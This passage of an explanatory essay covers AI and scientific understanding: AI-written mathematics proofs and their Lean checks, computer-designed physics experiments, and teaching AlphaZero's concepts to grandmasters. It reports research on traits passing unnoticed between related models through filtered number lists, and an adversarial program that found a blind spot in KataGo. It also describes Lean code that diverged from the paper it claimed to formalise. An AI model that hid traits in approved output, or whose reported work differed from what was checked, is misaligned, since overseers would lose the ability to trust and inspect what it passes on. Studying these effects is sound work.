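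Ideas that people would not have had are hard to evaluate. Artiles and colleagues built a version from papers published before 2025 and checked its top 10,000 combinations against papers from 2025. When it selected for coherence alone, it found 762 of the 2,424 combinations that researchers went on to use, about 36 times as many as chance. When it put 90% of the weight on avoiding what researchers were likely to propose, it found none. That might mean the most alien ideas were bad, or only that researchers did not think of them within a year. Somebody would have to carry out the projects to find out.

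Neither project shows that a system trained on human writing can form a concept that people lack. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only recombine concepts already in the literature. Every atom came from a human paper, so only the combination could be hard for readers to understand, and at worst they would probably have to learn about two unfamiliar fields.

### Learning from text that models wrote

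Human writing may become a smaller part of what models learn from. In 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its larger model R1. One of the smaller models solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that instead practised on problems and had its answers graded by a checker solved 47.0%. A model can therefore use text to pass on methods it discovered by practice. People can read that text too, which supports the view that shared records will keep science shared between humans and AI.

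Rare ideas can also disappear when models repeatedly learn from earlier models' output. Suppose one report in 1,000 describes an unusual kind of storm, and each new model learns from 1,000 reports sampled from the last model's output. The chance that the first sample omits the storm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and once that happens no later model can learn about it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output deteriorate, losing the unlikely cases first. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models largely avoided the problem if developers kept the original human text and added machine-written text to it. A scientific archive that kept its old papers and measurements would offer similar protection.

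Text from a model can also carry information that no reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists with suspicious content and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect generally did not appear when the two models were built from different base models. But related models could pick up traits from one another through a public record that people had read and approved. A preference for owls is far simpler than a scientific concept, and nobody has shown that a concept could spread in this way.

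Machine-written text might make science more uniform before making it stranger. Artiles and colleagues gave ten ideas from each method to an automated system that refined them, ran experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas centred on interpretability research, but eight of the ten resulting reports did. None of the alien ideas drifted toward interpretability. No model's weights changed, so this isn't a test of training. But later models trained on such reports would see more papers on an already popular subject and fewer on everything else.

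Uniformity would also make it harder to tell whether a result is right. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that human scientists who share data, methods and collaborators become more certain of their results, although their agreement is weaker evidence. The same reasoning applies to models. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of making a certain mistake, all ten would make it only once in ten billion times, but that would rise to one time in ten if nine of them had learned the answer from the tenth.

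## Mathematics in 2026: public proofs that few can follow

Agreement among AI systems is weak evidence when they have learned from one another. Mathematics has a check that doesn't depend on agreement, because a program can verify a formal proof whether a person or a machine wrote it. It also has a public format that people and machines both use. If shared records were enough to produce shared understanding, we would expect to see it first in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems wrote hundreds of proofs, their developers put most of them online, and programs checked many of them. But specialists learned very little from the most famous proof in the weeks after it appeared.

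### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from a few axioms and from results it has already accepted. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" while they work, but a finished proof must contain no "sorry" and no extra axioms. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a logical error. Not all AI-written proofs have been checked this way. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether such proofs were correct without expert review.

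The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so somebody still has to read that statement and its definitions and decide whether they match the theorem people care about. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative, and 1/0 equals 0 by convention, so a careless definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. A statement can also be trivially true because nothing satisfies its conditions. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a multiple of 7, because there are no such primes. These risks are manageable for a famous problem, since the statement is usually a small fraction of the code and many people can read it.

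The code can also differ from the paper that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example. They wrote a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the original equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. Astra found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted, so the code proves the theorem even though the written argument is still wrong.

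AI systems tend to depart from the papers they translate into Lean because they revise their code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process tests whether the code still follows the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system has to depart from the paper to get its code accepted.

### 166 pages on fluids

The best-known proof of the year concerns the equations of fluid flow, which also underlie ordinary weather forecasts. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main one is

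∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν measures viscosity (friction within the fluid) and f is an outside force. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a parcel of fluid, and the right-hand side lists what accelerates it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth the motion out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its official formulation has four versions, and a proof of any one of them is enough. In versions A and B, flows with no outside force stay smooth forever. In C and D, some flow under a smooth force breaks down.

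According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased model proved C and D. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems, and it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle an easier question about fluids with no viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version, and OpenAI published the code and a 166-page paper on 8 September. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* puts the cost of the computing at $6–10 million.

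OpenAI can describe the main idea in a paragraph. Anyone can choose a flow that breaks down and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but that force would normally become infinite too. The agents' flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti as it speeds up. The other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The result leaves open whether a viscous fluid could break down with no outside force.

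Few mathematicians think the result is wrong, because the Lean code compiled as expected. But James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper was "not written for humans" and didn't explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. The agents' full working isn't public, and neither is any version that people could realistically read. The agents sent 2.7 million messages about this problem, which would take a person more than five years to read at one a minute, day and night.

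### The checked proof and the written one

On 6 October, four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean code and the paper don't contain the same proof. OpenAI had described the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper.

One mismatch between the paper and the Lean code is in a lemma that bounds the size of an auxiliary equation's solution by the size of the input function. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper's version requires m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the code requires m + 5. Both arguments sum contributions from a two-dimensional grid of frequencies, where the number of points at distance r from the centre grows in proportion to r. In the paper, each contribution shrinks like 1/r³, so the total at distance r shrinks like 1/r², and the sum over all distances is finite. The code uses contributions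 that shrink like 1/r⁴, which also gives a finite sum but requires an extra derivative. This weaker bound is enough for the Lean proof because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. A mathematician who wanted to use the sharper bound on another problem would have to rely on the written argument, which no program has checked.

In the other case, the code and the paper bound the effect of pressure differently, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the velocity, while the code's also depends on how sharply the velocity changes from place to place. The code also uses a different chain of inequalities to derive its bound.

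Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If so, wherever the two differ, a program has checked only the code, which runs to thousands of lines that hardly anybody reads, and not the written proof that people are trying to follow.

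The study also includes a theorem that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. The theorem concerns all possible texts, so specialists may still be able to compare a particular lemma with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. They found checking by hand delicate and slow, but when they pointed GPT-6 Astra to each suspicious passage, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. Outsiders could do this work only because OpenAI had published both versions. As defenders of shared records promise, people who had not made the result could examine it and find a fault, even though hardly anybody understood it.

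In early November, two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the paper. So at the end of the year, most experts accept the theorem because of the code, but they do not yet fully understand the written proof.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI published a much larger collection on 6 October, the same day as Hansen's study. The unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and Hindustan Times reports that the collection has 722 papers in 372 groups of related results. One paper concerns another Millennium Problem, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their real parts were known to lie between 0 and 1, but nobody had ruled out values arbitrarily close to 1. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722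 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscript claims to rule out any above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal". Other manuscripts claim to settle the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a problem in operator algebras from the 1940s.

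*Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers on 7 October, a day after their release, because of a sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the 722, but that figure includes only problems noticed within a day. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification.

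Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalised in Lean. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers, and warns that some of the unformalised results could be wrong. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of these to be correct or fixable, and some of the rest to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians can't easily tell which kinds of question the model is good at, or how surprising its successes are.

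The quality of the writing varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague had found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have thrown it away as a journal editor. He knew the problem well and wanted to learn the answer, so he was the kind of reader the paper should have served.

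### A proof that OpenAI has not released

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. One concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about turning a needle in as little space as possible. The other concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third result is that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is part of another Millennium Problem, which also requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has positive mass.

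At last report, in early November, OpenAI had not released that 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. This may well save mathematicians from wasting months on a flawed proof. Meanwhile, people outside the committee and the company don't have a copy, so they can't tell whether its ideas are easy or impossibly hard.

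### How mathematicians responded

Before any of this happened, a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration describes proofs as valuable both for the certainty they give and for showing why a conclusion is true. It anticipated Hansen's criticism by warning that formalisations can go wrong in the translation between computer code and human concepts. It also recommends that mathematical organisations consider requiring a human description of the central arguments whenever an automated tool produces a result.

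Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on behalf of 25 Fields medallists. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems. They object that AI companies are competing to solve problems when doing so is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese summary, describes how they think mathematics normally develops. A solution brings new ideas, which mathematicians discuss and simplify until students can learn them from a textbook, and some ideas take decades or centuries to become widely used tools. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which such ideas grow. More than 8,000 mathematicians had signed the statement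 by October.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two criticisms of the statement. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't digested. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. But that proof, unlike the 166 pages, had human authors whom other mathematicians could question. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have rewarded people for decades for the number of papers they publish. He thinks it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it.

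Others objected to the October release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study that OpenAI had helped to assemble, had published recommendations on 29 September for releasing results more openly, based on comments from hundreds of mathematicians. It also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice for the October release but rejected that request because it wants to keep evaluating its models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. The group has not endorsed the results.

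Many mathematicians were enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the October release began a new era and mattered more than the Navier–Stokes solution. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called that solution a milestone but raised questions about credit and who will have access to such tools. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on the October results, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company has promised better explanations and citations in future. These plans suggest that OpenAI accepts much of the complaint about understanding, though it expects people to do most of the work of understanding the proofs after publication.

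### The four-colour theorem and Thurston

Mathematicians had a smaller version of this debate in 1976, when Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map in which neighbouring countries must differ. They assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, you could remove that country and colour the rest with four colours, because any smaller map needs at most four. Then you could put the country back and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements, showed that a smallest five-colour map must contain at least one of them, and used a computer to rule them all out.

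The proof became easier to trust over time. In the 1990s another team reduced the list to 633 arrangements, still using a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a fully formal version. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* describes how confidence gradually grew until almost everyone accepted the theorem. Half a century after the original proof, nobody has found one short enough to check by hand, so mathematicians have verified the theorem much more thoroughly than they have explained it. But people had at least designed the strategy, whereas with Navier–Stokes they are still trying to extract the strategy from the proof.

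William Thurston, a Fields medallist, discussed the case in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the controversy reflected people's desire to understand the theorem and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rejecting the question of how they prove theorems.

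Thurston had also proved theorems faster than others could absorb them. As a young man he settled many of the main questions about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He wrote up the results in a dense style for readers who already shared his background. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to stay away, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed plenty of interesting work remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and the field grew. One person had therefore produced the effect that the medallists fear from AI, and he avoided repeating it by changing how he communicated.

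People can also learn a lot from failing to prove something. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He looked at the differences between successive cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, these are 7, 19, 37 and 61, which in turn differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those go up by 6 each time. He made no progress on the theorem but discovered a general rule about powers. A printed proof of the theorem would not have taught him that rule, though he could still have explored the differences after reading one.

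### Results that people have taken further

The most encouraging example is from May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points on a plane, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. Erdős thought that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points could grow only slightly faster than n. The disproof shows that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs. Will Sawin of Princeton then refined the result, according to Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026). By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* cited further developments inspired by the work. Specialists were therefore building on an AI-generated result within about three months, though the claim about its wider influence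 comes from the company that produced it.

Reuse can also happen without understanding. Less than 15 hours after somebody posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, a largely AI-written paper claimed consequences for physics. In *Various and Sundry*, Peter Woit of Columbia University called the paper completely worthless. OpenAI's agents made much better use of the solution for fluids without viscosity, building on it within days, before any outside mathematician had seen it. If people are slow to digest such results, machines may extend them several times before anyone has explained the original ones.

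### Bad writing, haste or hard ideas

Much of the difficulty with the Navier–Stokes paper seems to come from how OpenAI produced it. The company published two days after it finished the Lean verification. It knew that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were pursuing related questions with AI tools. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI also knew about their approach. OpenAI denies seeing their work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster called OpenAI's paper terribly written. He criticised his own preliminary paper, which he felt forced to publish early, almost as harshly, but said that its introduction, unlike OpenAI's, contained all the key ideas.

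OpenAI had taken more care in August, when it released ten results from an early version of Astra. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's statement that people had prepared those manuscripts with the model's help. Gómez-Serrano also thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could advance the field after serious rewriting, a view that would make little sense if people could never understand its ideas.

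Human proofs can also take years to digest. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium Problem to be solved, in three papers totaling about 70 pages in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians took until 2006 to write out the full argument, at several times that length. Three months of struggling with 166 pages is therefore weak evidence that the ideas are foreign to people.

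The difficulty may also lie partly in the ideas. A search by 10,000 agents can produce an argument that works for no simple reason, just as nobody has found a short reason why four colours are enough for any map. Rewriting such an argument would give readers a clear account of a long calculation, but they still could not adapt it to a different fluid. Writing quality is also a less reliable sign of whether a proof is correct than it used to be. Terence Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing terribly and emphasising the wrong things, but AI can make a flawed proof look convincing. The Navier–Stokes paper is the reverse case, because most experts believe the result but can barely read the paper.

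The shortage of readers may matter more for the October manuscripts than either their prose or their ideas. Even at a week each, one specialist would need about 14 years to work through all 722, and reviewers get little credit for such work. Plus Magazine (2026) reports that at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that summer, Tao noted that nobody has ever won a medal for peer review and suggested that the field should place more value on checking solutions and explaining them clearly.

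## Can people be taught what machines discover?

People who want to explain a machine's result to others usually have to work it out for themselves first. Krenn's group has done this with computer-designed physics experiments for about a decade. It came to understand a new way to entangle photons, but only partly understood the gravitational-wave detectors it had designed by computer.

### Entanglement by path identity

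Two photons are entangled if measuring them gives matching results that nothing had fixed in advance. For example, both might turn out red or both green, though neither had a definite colour beforehand. Physicists make such pairs by shining a laser at certain crystals, which occasionally turn one photon into two. In 2014 Krenn wrote a program called Melvin that designed experiments by combining crystals, mirrors and other parts, calculated what each would produce, and kept the useful ones to build into later designs. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) describes a run of about 50,000 processor-hours that produced 21 kinds of entangled state.

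According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Krenn had supplied Melvin with two crystals and expected a pair of photons from each. In one of Melvin's designs, both pairs instead came from the same crystal, on paths that made them appear to have passed through both. Krenn and his colleagues then analysed the design themselves. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) reduced the principle to two requirements. The photons must be able to come from more than one source, and their paths must coincide so exactly that nobody can tell which one they came from.

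Suppose four paths, A, B, C and D, each lead to a detector. Crystal 1 can send a pair of red photons along A and B, and crystal 2 a red pair along C and D. Crystal 3 can send a green pair along A and C, and crystal 4 a green pair along B and D. (The colours stand for any property that can distinguish photons.) If the crystals produce two pairs and all four detectors fire, the pairs must have come from crystals 1 and 2 or from crystals 3 and 4, because any other combination leaves at least one path empty. Crystals 1 and 3, for example, would put two photons in A and none in D. The four photons must therefore be all red or all green, and if the crystals work in step, nothing in the apparatus determines which before the measurement. Physicists write this entangled state as (|RRRR⟩ + |GGGG⟩)/√2.

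The idea had a human precedent, which probably made it easier to recognise. Krenn saw in it features of an experiment from Leonard Mandel's laboratory in the early 1990s, and Hochrainer, Lahiri and colleagues (2021) subtitled their review of the subject "The awakening of a sleeping beauty". Lahiri (2018), in *Many-Particle Interferometry and Entanglement by Path Identity*, extended the principle to larger numbers of particles, and *Colloquium* (2026), a review of ways to entangle identical particles, covers path identity as one established method among several. So physicists now understand the machine's surprising design, and those who never used Melvin can build on it.

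### Theseus and the missing diagonals

Krenn's group counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. The same numbers occur in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Physicists can draw the four-crystal experiment as a square, with a point for each path and a line for each crystal. All four detectors fire when the active lines touch every point exactly once. The two red lines do this, and so do the two green ones.

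In the drawing, the diagonals A–D and B–C are unused. If a physicist put a blue crystal on each, the four photons could also all be blue, which would add a third term to the state. She can see this from the drawing without calculating anything, as de Regt and Dieks's criterion for an intelligible theory requires.

Krenn and Champion say that de Regt's work led directly to Theseus, a program the group introduced in 2021. Theseus searches over graphs rather than lists of laboratory equipment. It starts with many lines, adjusts the strength of each until the graph produces the desired state, and deletes unnecessary lines. In one problem the goal was heralded entanglement, in which extra photons signal that an entangled state has formed. The researchers immediately saw why Theseus's solution worked for photons with two possible values and extended it to photons with more. They still use Theseus's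 approach for most of their design work in quantum optics.

Theseus produces small solutions in a notation physicists can reason with, but it does not explain them. This is the group's own account, and nobody seems to have measured how much faster people understand a solution from Theseus than one from Melvin. The method also depends on a good notation to search in, which people had to find first.

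### What the detector designs do

The US observatory LIGO sends laser light down two arms, each 4 kilometres long, at right angles. A passing gravitational wave slightly stretches one arm while shortening the other, which changes how the returning beams combine. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program that searched for better layouts by simulating a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. Making a mirror perfectly transparent is the same as removing it, so the program could change the layout by gradually adjusting numbers, up to 187 of them for a grid of nine cells.

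After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the search had found more than 50 designs more sensitive than Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even when the researchers tuned Voyager for the same signals. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could therefore detect collisions 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space containing roughly 69 (4.1³) times as many of them. These comparisons left out the thermal motion of the mirrors. In some of the simplified designs, that motion produced far too much noise, so the researchers had to optimise those designs again with longer gaps between mirrors.

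The physicists did understand parts of the designs. Most of those they examined feed a laser into each arm from the side instead of splitting one beam at the corner. This layout responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO does but needs less laser power. One design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser. The design for detecting supernovae bounces light between two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. The light pushes the mirrors, and their movement changes the light in turn. This amplifies the signal about a thousandfold but increases the noise only a little. To test this explanation, the researchers gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulation so that light could not move it, and the amplification disappeared.

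This seems to conflict with Krenn's later statement that half a year of analysis had not been enough to understand the designs, especially since the team wrote in the 2023 paper that it had "conceptualized" three of them. But in the 2026 essay, Krenn and Champion say the "underlying big picture" was missing. The two accounts are compatible if the physicists could explain what individual parts do but not why those parts work so well together. Someone with the big picture could sketch a good detector for a new range of frequencies without running the search again, just as a physicist with the square can add the blue crystals.

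The researchers simplified three of the designs by hand, and the version of the neutron-star design they explained was only half as sensitive as the one the program had found. Some of what made the original better was therefore in the parts they removed, which their explanation does not cover.

### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero can't explain its chess moves in words, so anyone who wants to learn from it has to study its play or its internal representations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could read many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

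The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, represented by a vector v. Multiplying the activations by v gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a v that scores the preferred sequence at least as high as a worse one at each step, so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the two sequences. Many vectors might satisfy these conditions, so they chose one that used as few of the activations as possible. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids in its plans.

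Most of these candidate concepts were useless or familiar, so the researchers next tested which could be taught to another machine. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20% of a concept's example positions. Requiring the student to start with so little knowledge removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers trained the student on some examples and tested it on others. It learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

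To test whether a concept was new, the researchers fed AlphaZero's games and human grandmasters' games through the network. They kept the concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of the concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both filters. Because the test compares only games, it might count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but rarely get a chance to use it.

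Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They studied the sequences AlphaZero preferred in those puzzles, without any name or explanation for the concepts, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
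|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their published counts imply at least 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the reported error would give.

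The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The experiment with the machine student included a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero games or puzzles about a different concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which helps rule out an easier second test but not the possibility that the grandmasters just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. The scoring may also have hidden some understanding, since *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, mentions players who considered AlphaZero's move but chose another.

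In one puzzle a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Any serious player can follow this reasoning, but it is less clear, even to the researchers, what the puzzle has in common with the others in its group. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned to use it even though nobody could define it.

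### Go players after AlphaGo

The chess teaching involved only four students for a short time, but the whole Go profession has been studying superhuman programs for years. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded in similar positions, and these new moves became better on average.

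This might only show that players memorised the moves the program rates highest, which would raise their scores by definition. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found some support for this in a study of about 750,000 professional moves. Players improved most early in the game, when positions repeat most often and memorising helps most, and they chose the program's top move more often than before. But the essayist Henrik Karlsson, citing Shin's work, says that moves matching the program's choice account for only about 40% of the improvement. The rest came from other moves, which players could not have copied directly.

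How players studied also seems to have mattered. In an earlier paper, Shin and two colleagues found little improvement while professionals had only AlphaGo's games to study. Play improved after they got programs that showed the expected continuations and the chance of winning for each possible move. A player could then try her own move, see the program's reply, and look for the reason her move failed. None of these studies had a comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training may have contributed.

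A clearer example of a person learning an idea from a machine comes from Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Its method was to surround a group of KataGo's stones that formed a loop, a threat that KataGo often failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player without a computer's help. His opponent's moves changed from game to game, so he had to recognise the same opportunity in new positions rather than memorise a sequence.

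### An AI teacher

Pelrine had to extract the idea from the program's games. Krenn and Champion propose building AI systems that would explain such ideas themselves. Their "Teacher AI" would explain a solution that it or another system had found, at the student's level, and answer questions. Using scientists' simulators and mathematical tools, it could draw diagrams, produce new examples of the same idea and set exercises. The exercises are important because, as Messeri and Crockett warn, people easily believe they understand an explanation when they don't. A student who could design a modified detector would have better evidence that she had learned something than one who only felt she understood.

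Krenn and Champion compare this with learning from another person, which nobody does by examining that person's neurons. They doubt that looking inside an AI system is the best way to gain scientific understanding, because even a complete account of how it works might be too complicated for a person to use. Some recent evidence supports their view. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which handle the later stages of its calculation.

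AlphaZero and Melvin don't use language, so people can't ask them to explain their discoveries. Schut's team had to inspect AlphaZero's activations to find its concepts, but then taught them with ordinary chess puzzles. Researchers can therefore combine the two approaches, using inspection to locate an idea and a teacher to convey it.

Chatbots already explain textbook science to students, but the chatbots learned those explanations from human teachers and writers. Krenn and Champion say they have seen no practical effort to build a system that teaches discoveries people don't yet understand. They also ask what would motivate scientists to keep studying nature if they were reduced to passive students.

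### New words for machine concepts

A machine may need terms that its human students lack. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like an old one, so they taught with puzzles instead. Been Kim, a member of that team, has since worked with John Hewitt and others to try adding words to a language model's vocabulary.

In their 2025 experiments, the researchers gave a model an invented word and examples of answers that fitted it, such as very short ones. Training changed only the vector that represents the new word. Afterwards, a person could put the word in a request and get the corresponding kind of answer. The researchers also asked models what the new words meant. To check a definition, they used it in place of the word in new requests and measured whether the model still behaved the same way.

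Some definitions passed this test but would not have helped a person. One model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer, and asking for a "lack" answer did produce shorter answers. The researchers called such terms machine-only synonyms. A person and a machine can therefore use a word successfully and still understand it differently.

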